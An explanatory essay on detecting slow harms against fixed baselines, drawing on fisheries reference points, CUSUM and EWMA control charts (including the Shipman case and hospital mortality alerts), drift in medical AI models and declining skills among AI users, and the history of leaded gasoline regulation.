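Old catch records are the most common starting point. Poulsen's team estimated how much cod and ling lived in the northeastern North Sea and the neighboring Skagerrak in 1872. For cod off eastern Canada, Schijns, Pauly and two co-authors compiled catch data from 1508 to 2019 and fitted a population model to them. According to Ocean Past News (2021), they concluded that the stock might have avoided collapse if boats had taken about 200,000 tonnes a year.

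Catches are an indirect measure of abundance, since a larger catch may mean more boats, not more fish. Better record-keeping can also distort the comparison. *The 'presentist bias' in time-series data* (Zeller and Pauly, 2018) describes what happens when officials start counting catches they used to miss but don't correct the older figures. If the true catch falls from 100,000 tonnes to 80,000 while the share that officials record rises from 70% to 90%, the records show an increase from 70,000 tonnes to 72,000.

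Archaeology can reach further back. In *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* (2025), Lilkendey, Hegg and colleagues analyzed the ear bones of 213 New Zealand snapper, 63 of them from Māori refuse heaps dating from the 13th to the 18th century. These bones grow in layers whose chemistry reflects the water the fish lived in. The older snapper used estuaries more than modern ones, which keep to saltier water. The researchers link the change to industrialization in the 19th century, when farmland doubled. But they had no bones from between the 18th century and 1975, so they can't date the change closely. The bones also don't show how many snapper there were.

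Older people can fill some of these gaps if researchers can check their memories against a record. Lilkendey and colleagues cite interviews in which Māori elders remembered far more pigeons, eels and kiwi than younger people considered normal.

### A harvest rule with numbers

To turn such evidence into a catch limit, managers often compare today's stock with the unfished stock, written *B*₀. *Technical Guidance for Estimating Reference Points Used for Stock Status Determination* (Methot, Karp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from the "virgin" stock that existed before fishing began. The unfished stock can be a model's prediction of the amount of spawning fish there would be if nobody fished.

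The United States and Canada use such a rule for Pacific hake, a fish they share. Johnson, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Status of the Pacific Hake (whiting) stock in U.S. and Canadian waters*, explain that the rule allows fishing at the full rate while the stock is above 40% of *B*₀. Below that, the catch limit falls in a straight line until it reaches zero at 10%. If *S* is the present stock and *h* the share that full fishing removes each year, then

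catch limit = *hS* above 40% of *B*₀, and (4/3)*h*(*S* − 0.1*B*₀) between 10% and 40%

The table applies this to an imaginary stock that would be 1,000,000 tonnes without fishing, with *h* at 20%. The last column shows what happens if scientists have data only from depleted years and estimate the unfished stock at 500,000 tonnes.

| Present stock (tonnes) | Share of true *B*₀ | Limit using true *B*₀ | Limit if *B*₀ is put at 500,000 |
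|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 60% | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 400,000 | 40% | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 300,000 | 30% | 53,000 | 60,000 |
| 200,000 | 20% | 27,000 | 40,000 |
| 150,000 | 15% | 13,000 | 27,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0 | 13,000 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The mistaken estimate does no damage while fish are plentiful, but it lets full fishing continue until four-fifths of the original stock is gone, and it stops fishing only when 5% is left. If the next generation of scientists re-estimated *B*₀ from its own years, when fish were even scarcer, the limits would fall along with the stock. Schijns and Pauly (2021) looked for this kind of error in official assessments that had used shortened catch series.

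Hake has a better baseline than most stocks, because catches before 1966, when the data begin, were negligible. Even so, Johnson and colleagues' estimate of the 2025 stock, about 67% of *B*₀, had a 95% interval from 29% to 157%. The rule gave a catch limit of about 561,000 tonnes, but there was an 11% chance the stock was already below the 40% line.

In 2026 the officials who set the limit chose 380,000 tonnes, less than the rule would have allowed, according to the Federal Register (2026). The latest survey had found the lowest stock in its history, and a US government shutdown had kept that survey's age data and other recent data out of the model. The limit was still more than twice what boats had managed to catch in 2024, so it may not have restrained anyone.

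### When nature has changed too

A static *B*₀ assumes that the sea could still support as many fish as it once did. A dynamic *B*₀ is the stock that would exist this year if nobody had ever fished, given how growth, survival and breeding have changed.

Suppose warmer water has cut the imaginary fishery's unfished stock from 1,000,000 tonnes to 600,000, and 300,000 tonnes remain. The stock is at 30% of the static figure but 50% of the dynamic one, so the dynamic version allows full fishing. If the warmer sea could support only 350,000 tonnes, the static rule would keep limits reduced until the stock reached 400,000 tonnes, which it could never do even without fishing.

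That can happen to real stocks. In June 2026 the New England Fishery Management Council held a workshop on the dispute, and its *Key Literature Related to Dynamic Reference Points* (2026) summarizes 15 studies. In one, Morgan and colleagues found that two of three Canadian cod stocks had periods when they would have barely grown or would have shrunk even with no fishing. In another, Hansell and colleagues concluded that fishing probably depleted the yellowtail flounder of Georges Bank, off New England, but that warmer water had since held back its recovery.

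A dynamic baseline can excuse overfishing. Young fish may be scarce because fewer survive in warmer water or because boats have caught their parents. If scientists wrongly attribute the scarcity to warming, they lower *B*₀, the stock looks healthier, and the boats can take more. Klaer and colleagues observed that accepting a natural cause lets managers "off the hook". Turcotte and colleagues (2026) found that dynamic estimates for cod in the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence collapsed after 1990 along with the stock. They called the resulting optimism an instance of shifting baseline syndrome.

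For many stocks the choice makes little difference. Berger (2019) compared the two methods for 18 stocks on the US West Coast and found that most results differed by less than 10%, though one differed by 72%. In simulations of Australian fisheries, dynamic rules tended to allow higher catches and sometimes left fewer fish. But *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) found that adaptive rules could protect stocks better in poor periods. The results may depend on whether managers respond to bad conditions by fishing more lightly, which protects the stock, or by lowering the target, which may not.

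Methot and colleagues recommend presuming that fishing caused a decline until someone shows otherwise. They cite workshops that asked for consistent evidence of environmental change, similar changes in several stocks, and good reason to think the old conditions won't soon return. They also describe a compromise with two baselines, in which managers use the long-term figure to decide when to cut fishing and present conditions to set the recovery target. In the example with 600,000 tonnes, managers would reduce fishing when the stock fell below 400,000 tonnes but call it recovered at 240,000. This seems the most sensible answer, because it protects a shrinking stock whatever the cause, though Methot and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried it.

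### Which past to choose

Even a perfect estimate of the unfished stock can't show how many fish there ought to be. American managers often aim to keep a stock at about 40% of its unfished size because they expect that level to produce large catches over the long run. Someone who cared more about seals or divers might want 70%.

Choosing a date is a value judgment too. Lilkendey and colleagues suggest that snapper returning to their pre-industrial habits would show that restoration had worked. But Polynesian settlers had cleared much of New Zealand's forest centuries before industrialization, so the pre-industrial coast was not pristine. In *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (2023), Alleway, Klein and colleagues want baselines to draw on Indigenous and cultural knowledge as well as ecology. That would give more people a say, but someone would still have to choose a date.

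The objection applies equally to a rolling baseline, which treats whatever happened recently as acceptable without anyone having to defend it. Keeping the measurement separate from the goal avoids much of the problem. For example, a school can record that its students do long division worse than they did in 2019 and then openly decide that the decline is acceptable.

### What is still available for AI

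Four kinds of baseline could reveal a slow harm from AI, and late 2026 is already too late for some uses of them:

| Baseline | Available in late 2026? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A dated measurement from before adoption | Only where records exist or the tool has not yet arrived | Other things have changed since |
| A group without the tool | In some places, but such groups are shrinking | Its members may be unusual or use AI anyway |
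| A test kept unchanged | Yes, though comparing with the past requires old results | Questions leak or become outdated |
| An absolute minimum | Yes, at any time | It ignores losses above the line |

Clinics can still consult their colonoscopy records from before AI, and researchers can sample web pages from before 2022. But nobody can go back and test a programmer who has used AI daily since 2023. The best option is to measure that person's unaided performance now and keep the result as a fixed baseline. If the skill has already fallen from 100 to 90, a trigger set 5 points below today's level will fire only at 85, after a loss of 15 points.

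A comparison group that doesn't use AI serves the same purpose as dynamic *B*₀ in fisheries, except that researchers can observe the group instead of modeling it. Suppose exam scores have fallen by 10 points from a dated baseline among students who use AI, and by 6 among similar students who don't. The comparison suggests that AI caused 4 points of the loss. A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs that estimate, but a school deciding whether students need more help needs to know the full 10-point loss. The estimate may be too low if teachers have made lessons easier for everyone because most of the class uses AI.

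A test that stays the same must also be marked to the same standard, or its results will have the same bias as the catch records. Examiners could mark old and new papers together without knowing the dates.

An absolute minimum is based on what the job requires, so it can be set without past data. For example, a hospital could require its doctors to find a certain share of growths without AI. But if the minimum were 60%, a team could fall from 95% to 61% without triggering a response, so the hospital should also keep a baseline measured on a known date.

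The fisheries presumption about causes doesn't carry over to every harm from AI. Fishing clearly removes fish, but trust in American institutions had fallen a long way before generative AI existed. Presuming that AI is to blame is more reasonable where experiments have shown that it can cause the harm, as they have for harm to some kinds of learning.

### Making a slow trend look sudden

A graph with a fixed baseline can show a large loss and still leave people unmoved if it slopes gently. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of showing the same warming. Some people saw a town's winter temperatures over several decades, and others saw only whether its lake had frozen each year. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the freezing record judged the impact of climate change to be greater.

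The average ratings differed by 0.4 standard deviations (*d* = 0.40). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Modeling and follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested that the yes-or-no record made people see a sudden shift that was not in the data.

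A steady trend can easily produce this impression. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter average is below 0°C, that average typically varies by about 1°C from year to year, and the climate warms by half a degree a decade. As the long-run average rises from −1.5°C to 1.5°C, the share of winters with ice falls from 93% to 84%, 69%, 50%, 31%, 16% and 7%. The decline is fastest in the middle, but there is no abrupt change in any decade. Even so, mostly frozen years followed by mostly unfrozen ones can look like two separate eras on a chart.

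The case for using such charts is that both records are true, and residents may care more about skating than about average temperatures. People also tend to get used to gradual warming, as the study of Twitter posts found, so the illusion of a sudden shift may offset their tendency to underestimate the change. But people who believe the climate shifted suddenly in 1995 may look for a cause in that year, or think the problem has passed when the lake next freezes. They may also stop trusting whoever showed them the chart.

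Anyone can create the same effect by choosing a convenient cutoff. If the pass mark is 25% and every doctor in a clinic slips from finding growths in 26% of examinations to 24%, the entire staff goes from passing to failing after a 2-point decline.

A yes-or-no chart seems legitimate if its threshold matters in practice, such as the point at which ice can no longer hold a skater, and if the chart's maker chose that threshold before looking at the data. The full series should appear beside it. If people stop worrying once they see both, they were alarmed only because the first chart made a gradual change look sudden. An agency that has agreed on a trigger in advance has less need for such charts, because it must act on the total loss however gradual the decline looks.

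## Statistical charts that detect slow change

A fixed baseline shows how much has been lost overall, but most indicators vary from one reading to the next, so an agency also needs a rule for telling a real loss from chance variation. Factories have the same problem. A piston ring manufacturer measures a few rings at a time and has to decide whether a slight change in diameter means a machine is wearing out. Statisticians designed charts for such decisions in the 20th century, and hospitals now use them to monitor deaths.

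### Why judging each reading alone misses drift

The simplest chart, the Shewhart chart, tests each reading separately. It signals when a reading is more than 3σ from the baseline μ₀, where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, a measure of how much readings usually vary. If readings follow a bell curve and nothing has changed, chance alone produces a signal about once in 370 readings (0.27%).

That figure of 370 is the chart's average run length, the average number of readings before it signals. A good chart has a long average run length when nothing has changed and a short one after a real change.

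Suppose an index with a standard deviation of 4 points falls permanently by 2 points. Each new reading has only a 0.64% chance of crossing the limit, so the average run length is about 155 readings, or 155 years at one reading a year. Because the chart uses only the latest reading, twenty readings in a row could fall just below the baseline without a signal, although the chance of that in an unchanged process is about one in a million.

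### Adding up small shortfalls

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total. Let *z*ₜ be the number of standard deviations by which reading *t* is worse than the baseline. For something that should stay high, *z*ₜ = (μ₀ − *x*ₜ)/σ, where *x*ₜ is the reading. Then

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*), starting from *C*₀ = 0

and the chart signals when *C*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains the two adjustments. A plain running total wanders further and further from zero by chance, so the formula subtracts a small allowance, *k*, from every reading to pull the total back. It also resets a negative total to zero. Otherwise, ten good years would build up credit that could hide the start of a decline.

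The usual choice for *k* is half the size of the change one most wants to catch. Raising *h* makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, smooths the readings instead:

*E*ₜ = *λz*ₜ + (1 − *λ*)*E*ₜ₋₁, starting from *E*₀ = 0

Here *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest reading. If *λ* is 0.25, the newest reading counts for 25%, the one before for 19% and the one before that for 14%. Once the chart has run for a while, it signals when *E*ₜ exceeds *L*√(*λ*/(2 − *λ*)), where *L*, often about 3, sets how strict the limit is.

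Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* applies both methods to the same 16 readings. These are the last six, treating high values as bad:

| Reading | *z* | EWMA (*λ* = 0.25, limit 1.13) | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
| 13 | 2.6 | 0.86 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 3.6 |
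| 16 | 2.0 | 1.17 | 5.1 |

Both charts signal at reading 16. No single reading is 3σ from the baseline, so a Shewhart chart would not have signaled at all.

The next table compares average run lengths after a sudden, lasting change. The CUSUM figures come from tables published by the software company SAS.

| Size of change | Shewhart, 3σ limits | CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 | CUSUM, *k* = 0.25, *h* = 8 |
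|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 368 |
| 0.25σ | 281 | 139 | 84 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 11 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because that CUSUM gives false alarms about as often as the Shewhart chart. It detects a half-sigma change more than five times as fast. The Shewhart chart is slightly quicker for a very large change, and Bourazas notes that people often run both. These figures are for charts that detect changes in either direction. An agency concerned only with deterioration can monitor just that direction, which roughly doubles the time between false alarms.

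Individual results vary widely around these averages. A Shewhart chart has about a 24% chance of a false alarm in its first 100 readings. A chart can also detect a change unusually early by luck. In a simulated example, Bourazas raises a process's average by 0.2σ after ten samples of five readings, and the CUSUM signals on the third sample after the change because the random numbers happened to run high. The approximation in the same lecture gives an average of about 22 samples.

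### How long a steady decline takes

A creeping harm is usually a gradual drift rather than a sudden drop of half a standard deviation. Zou, Liu and Wang (2009) observe in *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* that research on control charts has mostly concerned sudden shifts.

Suppose an indicator worsens by *d* standard deviations every period, measured against a fixed baseline. Ignoring noise, the shortfall after *t* periods is *dt*. For the first *k*/*d* periods this is smaller than *k*, so the CUSUM stays at zero. After another *s* periods, the amounts above *k* add up to about *ds*²/2, which reaches *h* when *s* = √(2*h*/*d*). The chart therefore signals after about

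*k*/*d* + √(2*h*/*d*) periods

With *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 and *d* = 0.05, that is 10 + 14, or about 24 periods. An annual index that usually varies by 4 points and is losing 0.2 points a year would set off the chart after about 24 years, by which time it would have lost about 4.8 points.

Real data contain noise, which tends to bring the signal forward when the drift is slow. F. F. Gan calculated average run lengths under drift in 1992 for a CUSUM with *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 8, and R Documentation's *xDcusum.arl* lists them:

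| Decline per period | Formula | Gan's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | 65 | 52 |
| 0.02σ | 41 | 35 |
| 0.05σ | 23 | 21 |
| 0.1σ | 15 | 15 |

A chart that judges each reading alone takes an average of 96 periods to detect a drift of 0.01σ per period, according to RDocumentation, which cites a 1991 paper by Aerne, Champ and Rigdon. At 0.05σ per period, a Shewhart chart with 3σ limits takes about 30 periods, only nine more than Gan's CUSUM. The CUSUM's advantage is smaller than for a lasting half-sigma change because a drift eventually becomes large enough for any chart with a fixed baseline to detect. Choosing a fixed baseline therefore matters more than choosing a sophisticated chart.

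### When smoothing becomes a rolling baseline

The EWMA also serves as a forecast of the next reading. Using it as the baseline, and investigating only when a new reading falls well below it, brings back the problem of the rolling baseline, because the EWMA falls along with the readings during a slow decline.

Each period, the smoothed value closes a fraction *λ* of the gap between itself and the latest reading. If the gap is *g*, the smoothed value falls by *λg*. The gap stops growing once the smoothed value is falling as fast as the indicator, which happens when *λg* = *d*. The largest visible gap is therefore

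*g* = *d*/*λ*

With *d* at 0.05σ and *λ* at 0.2, the gap never exceeds 0.25σ, however long the decline lasts. A five-year rolling average leaves a gap of 3*d*, the same as *λ* = 1/3.

An EWMA chart with a fixed target uses the same smoothed value but compares it with μ₀. In this example, the smoothed value comes to lag 0.2σ behind the indicator and then falls at the same rate. If *L* is 3, the limit is 1σ below the target, and the smoothed value crosses it after 24 periods, as the CUSUM did. A monitoring plan that mentions an EWMA should therefore state whether staff will compare the smoothed value with a fixed target or compare new readings with the smoothed value.

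More complicated charts seem to add little. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (Knoth, Woodall and colleagues, 2021) reviewed dozens of proposals, many of which feed the output of one chart into another, and found no benefit over an ordinary CUSUM or EWMA in fair comparisons. Earlier studies had often assumed that the change began on the first day of monitoring, which favors charts that give old readings too much weight. When the change comes later, the old readings dilute it. If a yearly indicator holds steady for 20 years and then spends five years 1σ lower, the average of all 25 readings falls by only 0.2σ.

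### A chart for yes-or-no results

Many outcomes have only two values, such as whether a doctor found an adenoma during a colonoscopy. A CUSUM can add up evidence from each case. Let *p*₀ be the baseline rate and *p*₁ the lower rate one wants to detect. Each examination adds a score:

- ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the doctor finds an adenoma
- ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)] if not

As before, the total resets to zero whenever it becomes negative. The Polish colonoscopy study found a fall in unaided detection from 28.4% to 22.4%. With those rates, an examination that finds an adenoma subtracts 0.237 and one that doesn't adds 0.080. If the true rate is still 28.4%, the total tends to fall by about 0.0098 per case. If the rate has dropped to 22.4%, the total rises on average by

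0.776 × 0.0805 − 0.224 × 0.2373 ≈ 0.0093 per case

At its average rate of rise, the chart's score would reach a threshold of 4 after roughly 430 unaided examinations. The average wait is nearer 340, because resetting the score to zero whenever it would go negative cancels some early chance results that would delay the alarm. A false alarm would occur about once in 6,000 examinations.

The 648 unaided examinations in the Polish study's later period add up to about 6.1, so this chart would have signaled before the end of the three months. But that calculation uses a *p*₁ chosen with hindsight and pools all 19 doctors. Each doctor performed only about 34 unaided examinations in that period, so a chart for one doctor would take more than three years to reach 430 examinations.

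The baseline is uncertain too, because the 28.4% rate came from only 795 examinations. The true earlier rate could easily have been 26.8%. If so, false alarms would come about every 1,900 examinations instead of every 6,000. A clinic therefore needs a large baseline sample to monitor for a small decline.

Patients also differ in their risk of dying. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, describes a version of the chart by Steiner and colleagues that gives each patient their own expected risk. In a chart designed to detect a doubling in the odds of death, the death of a patient with a 2% expected risk adds 0.67, while the death of one with a 50% risk adds only 0.29. A surgeon who takes difficult cases is then less likely to set off a false alarm, provided the hospital has estimated the risks well.

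### Harold Shipman's patients

The best-known test of these methods on real deaths concerns Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. Most were older women, so individual deaths rarely looked suspicious and only the total was extraordinary.

*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes how Richard Baker, a professor who reviewed Shipman's practice, compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed with the number expected based on other local doctors. By 1998, Shipman had signed 224 more than expected for patients aged 65 and over, almost exactly the number of confirmed victims of that age. A CUSUM-type chart could in theory have raised the alarm at the end of 1985, nearly 13 years before Shipman's arrest, but nobody had the data because the health service did not compile death rates for individual family doctors.

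The 1985 date also depends on the baseline. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) found that the alarm would have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. Evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into events at an English hospital's neonatal unit, put the signal in Shipman's data about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about him. That estimate comes from a later analysis that used data only from 1993 onward.

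In that analysis, a team at Imperial College London charted patient deaths for 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. At the same rate, the 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have set off about 320 alarms, almost all of them about innocent people.

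Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommended treating such a chart as a "screening tool" that prompts a cautious investigation in several stages. They thought it feasible to monitor whole practices, though one doctor's excess deaths are harder to detect in a total that includes the patients of several colleagues.

### Hospitals and medical AI

English hospitals have used CUSUM charts routinely since 2007. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, an Imperial College system produces monthly alerts for 122 diagnoses and procedures at every general acute hospital trust. Soon after it started, its alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care. The hospitals regulator, the Care Quality Commission, receives a copy of every alert and can ask a trust to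 investigate, so someone is responsible for following up, which a chart alone can't ensure. According to *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, a panel of clinicians and analysts then reviews the trust's reply.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) used a fixed baseline in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*. They used records from 2001 to 2004 to set the expected rate of newborns in poor condition five minutes after birth, then monitored births in 2005 against that rate.

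AI systems used in medicine can drift too. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the views of experts convened by the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, where several of the authors work. They distinguish changes in the data a model receives, in how common the outcome is, and in the relationship between the data and the outcome. Gradual drift might take five to ten years and abrupt drift only days or weeks. In one case, a software update to a mammography machine tripled the share of women an AI system flagged for further tests, although nobody had changed the AI.

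Rotalinti and colleagues recommend setting warning and action thresholds in advance, based on how much a mistake would hurt patients. They say slow drift may not require immediate retraining if performance stays within those thresholds. This is reasonable if the thresholds are set relative to the model's performance when the regulator first approved it. But their review defines drift as a difference between two blocks of data, and comparing each block with the one before would create a rolling baseline.

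Their illustration of the process also resets drift to zero after each intervention, which is right if the intervention restores the original performance. But suppose a hospital updates its model whenever sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model detects, has fallen by 5 points, and each update recovers only 3. If staff reset the count to zero every time, the model will have lost 10 points after five updates, even though every review followed the rules. Keeping the original test results on the same chart would prevent this.

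### Why social indicators are harder

Factories can measure parts all day, but many social indicators have one reading a year. More frequent readings help if each is about as precise as an annual one and their errors are independent. For the earlier drift of 0.05σ a year, with thresholds from Bourazas's tables and a false alarm roughly once a century, an annual CUSUM would signal after about 18 years and a monthly one after about nine. Splitting an annual survey into twelve monthly ones would help much less, because each would be noisier.

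Errors in successive readings are often correlated. A recession or a scandal can affect a trust survey for several years in a row, and a CUSUM then counts the same shock repeatedly, as if each reading were new evidence. In Bourazas's example, a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and chart the prediction errors. This makes slow harms harder to detect, because the prediction absorbs part of the decline. With a correlation of 0.5, a lasting fall of 1 point appears in full in the first prediction error but as only half a point in later ones.

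A changed definition, such as a reworded survey question or a new diagnostic code, can look exactly like a real change. The safest approach is to use the old and new methods side by side for a while and adjust the baseline by the measured difference. Restarting the chart would hide any loss that had already accumulated.

Watching many indicators multiplies false alarms. If an agency runs 50 independent charts that each give a false alarm every 465 periods on average, it will get one about every nine periods. Raising *h* from 5 to about 8.9 would bring the whole set back to one every 465 periods. A half-sigma change would then take about 101 periods to detect instead of 38, but the delay for slow declines would grow proportionally less. By the drift formula, a decline of 0.05σ a year would take 29 years to detect instead of 24.

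The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. An agency can tolerate several false alarms a year if the first step is to spend two days checking the data, but not if each alarm automatically triggers a product ban or a police inquiry. Officials who see frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. A sensible plan would be to check the records first, then look for changes in who or what was measured, and only then consider restrictions.

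### What an alarm can reveal about the cause

A CUSUM gives a rough date for the start of a change, just after the total was last at zero. For a slow drift, this date is too late. In the example that took 24 years, the total stayed near zero for the first ten, so an investigator who trusted the chart would look for a cause dating from about ten years after the decline began. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring* describes a chart built for drift that estimates both its start and its rate.

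Even a chart that dates a change correctly doesn't identify its cause. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, the signal alone would not have shown that Shipman was a murderer. Changes in a medical AI model's performance can be even harder to interpret. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a sepsis prediction model may lead doctors to treat patients earlier, which changes the patients' condition, the tests doctors order and the link between symptoms and diagnosis. The model's measured accuracy could then fall partly because the model was helping patients.

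A comparison group can help show whether AI is responsible for a decline, but it can also add noise. If the two groups' errors are independent, the difference between them is about 1.4 times as noisy as either group alone, so a drift that would take 24 years to detect in one group takes about 31 in the comparison. But if recessions and changes in the test affect both groups equally, subtracting one from the other removes that noise, and the comparison may detect the drift sooner than one group alone would.

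## How leaded gasoline and tobacco came to be regulated

Detecting a slow harm doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. Scientists warned about leaded gasoline before it went on sale in 1923, but no federal health rule limited it until the 1970s. Researchers had strong evidence against cigarettes by 1950, yet American consumption didn't peak until 1963. Both histories are documented well enough to date each stage and identify where the delays occurred.

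### Five deaths and a seven-month study

In December 1921, chemists at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault that limited their power. In October 1922, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?* that the director of the service's chemistry division opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and expected ordinary use to reveal any danger. Ordinary use would have revealed the danger of a fast poison, but lead dust does its harm slowly.

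In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers making the lead additive for gasoline at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines released a study that found little danger to the public from exhaust fumes. GM had paid for the study, and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, had the right under its contract to approve anything the bureau published.

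Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, when the Surgeon General held a conference on the question. A committee of medical experts then had about seven months to study the risk. It examined 252 men in Ohio:

| Group | Used or handled leaded gasoline | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 77 | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 57 | 21 |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust, for comparison | – | 61 |

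In *ETHYL*, Kovarik (2005) reports that some men had damaged red blood cells, but none had obvious lead poisoning. The committee estimated the public's exposure from an Ethyl laboratory test in which about 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik objects that the engine had run for only 1,000 hours, and that lead would not keep accumulating there at the same rate. The committee reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban.

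The members of the Surgeon General's committee on leaded gasoline knew that they could have missed a slow harm. They warned that small amounts of lead stored in the body might eventually cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research. But they set no deadline for it and specified no finding that would require anyone to reconsider allowing leaded gasoline. The government did not continue the study, and Ethyl's scientists took over the research.

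In April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that leaded gasoline would be nearly universal before the public and the government noticed (quoted in Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). From 1930 to 1976, about 90% of American gasoline contained lead.

### Kehoe's case that lead was natural

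The industry's leading scientist was Robert Kehoe, a physician who was Ethyl's medical director and ran a university laboratory that the industry funded. At the 1925 conference he promised that Ethyl would stop selling leaded gasoline at once if anyone showed it was an actual hazard. Nriagu (1998) argues in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that this put the burden of proof on the public while the industry controlled most of the evidence. Asking for data is reasonable if someone independent is collecting it. Kehoe's promise also didn't say how much harm would count or who would decide.

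Kovarik sums up Kehoe's position in four claims: people naturally absorb lead, the body can cope with it, it is harmless below a threshold, and the public was far below that threshold. The first claim is partly true, because soil and rock contain lead. To find the threshold, Kehoe had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years. Doctors came to diagnose lead poisoning at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood (μg/dL) in adults and 60 in children, levels at which they could see symptoms.

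Kehoe's research was weak in its choice of comparison groups. He first compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant who didn't. The second group also had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that this was normal. When critics said the whole plant was contaminated, he tested people in a Mexican village and found lead there as well. But Needleman (1998) reports in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the villagers cooked and ate from pottery that contained lead, and that Kehoe had measured the lead in the dishes and dismissed it.

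He also told a Senate committee in 1966 that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War, even though traffic had grown. Needleman points out that the early samples had come more often from industrial sites. The apparent decline could therefore have come from the change in sampling sites, just as a trend in fish catches could come from officials recording them more completely over time.

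### Patterson's older baseline

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead to work out the age of the Earth when he found that stray lead was contaminating his chemicals and samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory to keep it out, which let him measure much smaller amounts than Kehoe could.

According to Caltech, Patterson estimated in September 1965 that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. His evidence came to include Greenland ice, tuna from deep water and mummies from before the Iron Age. He argued that the levels Kehoe called "normal" were only typical, and that "natural" should mean the level before people contaminated the environment.

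Suppose the natural amount of lead in a body is 1 unit, a typical city resident has 100 and a garage worker has 150. The worker has only 1.5 times as much lead as the typical resident, but both have at least 100 times the natural amount, so the difference between them is a small part of the problem.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that readers could see how wrong it was. He thought people had adapted to the lead around them. Patterson replied that a few thousand years was far too short a time to adapt. He also rejected a sharp threshold for harm and expected the damage to increase continuously with exposure.

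Patterson had much better evidence of exposure than of harm. A hundredfold increase shows that present levels are not natural, but some increases that large might do little damage. According to Needleman, Patterson still lost funding over his challenge, as the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew his research contracts after Ethyl representatives visited him. Needleman later fought the lead industry himself, so he is not a neutral historian, and this part of his account relies on a letter from Patterson.

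### How the health rule got through

In 1925 the Surgeon General told the conference that no federal law let the Public Health Service stop the sale of tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful. The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power to regulate fuel. It also required large cuts in other pollutants from cars, and GM planned to meet them with catalytic converters, devices that clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins converters, so new cars would need unleaded fuel regardless of how lead affected people's health.

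*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) is an account by the two young EPA employees who drafted the health rule. Their first proposal, in February 1972, was meant to keep lead in city air below a set level. Scientists objected that the link between lead in air and lead in blood was uncertain. In January 1973 the agency proposed a different rule, based partly on evidence that children were swallowing contaminated dirt and dust near roads.

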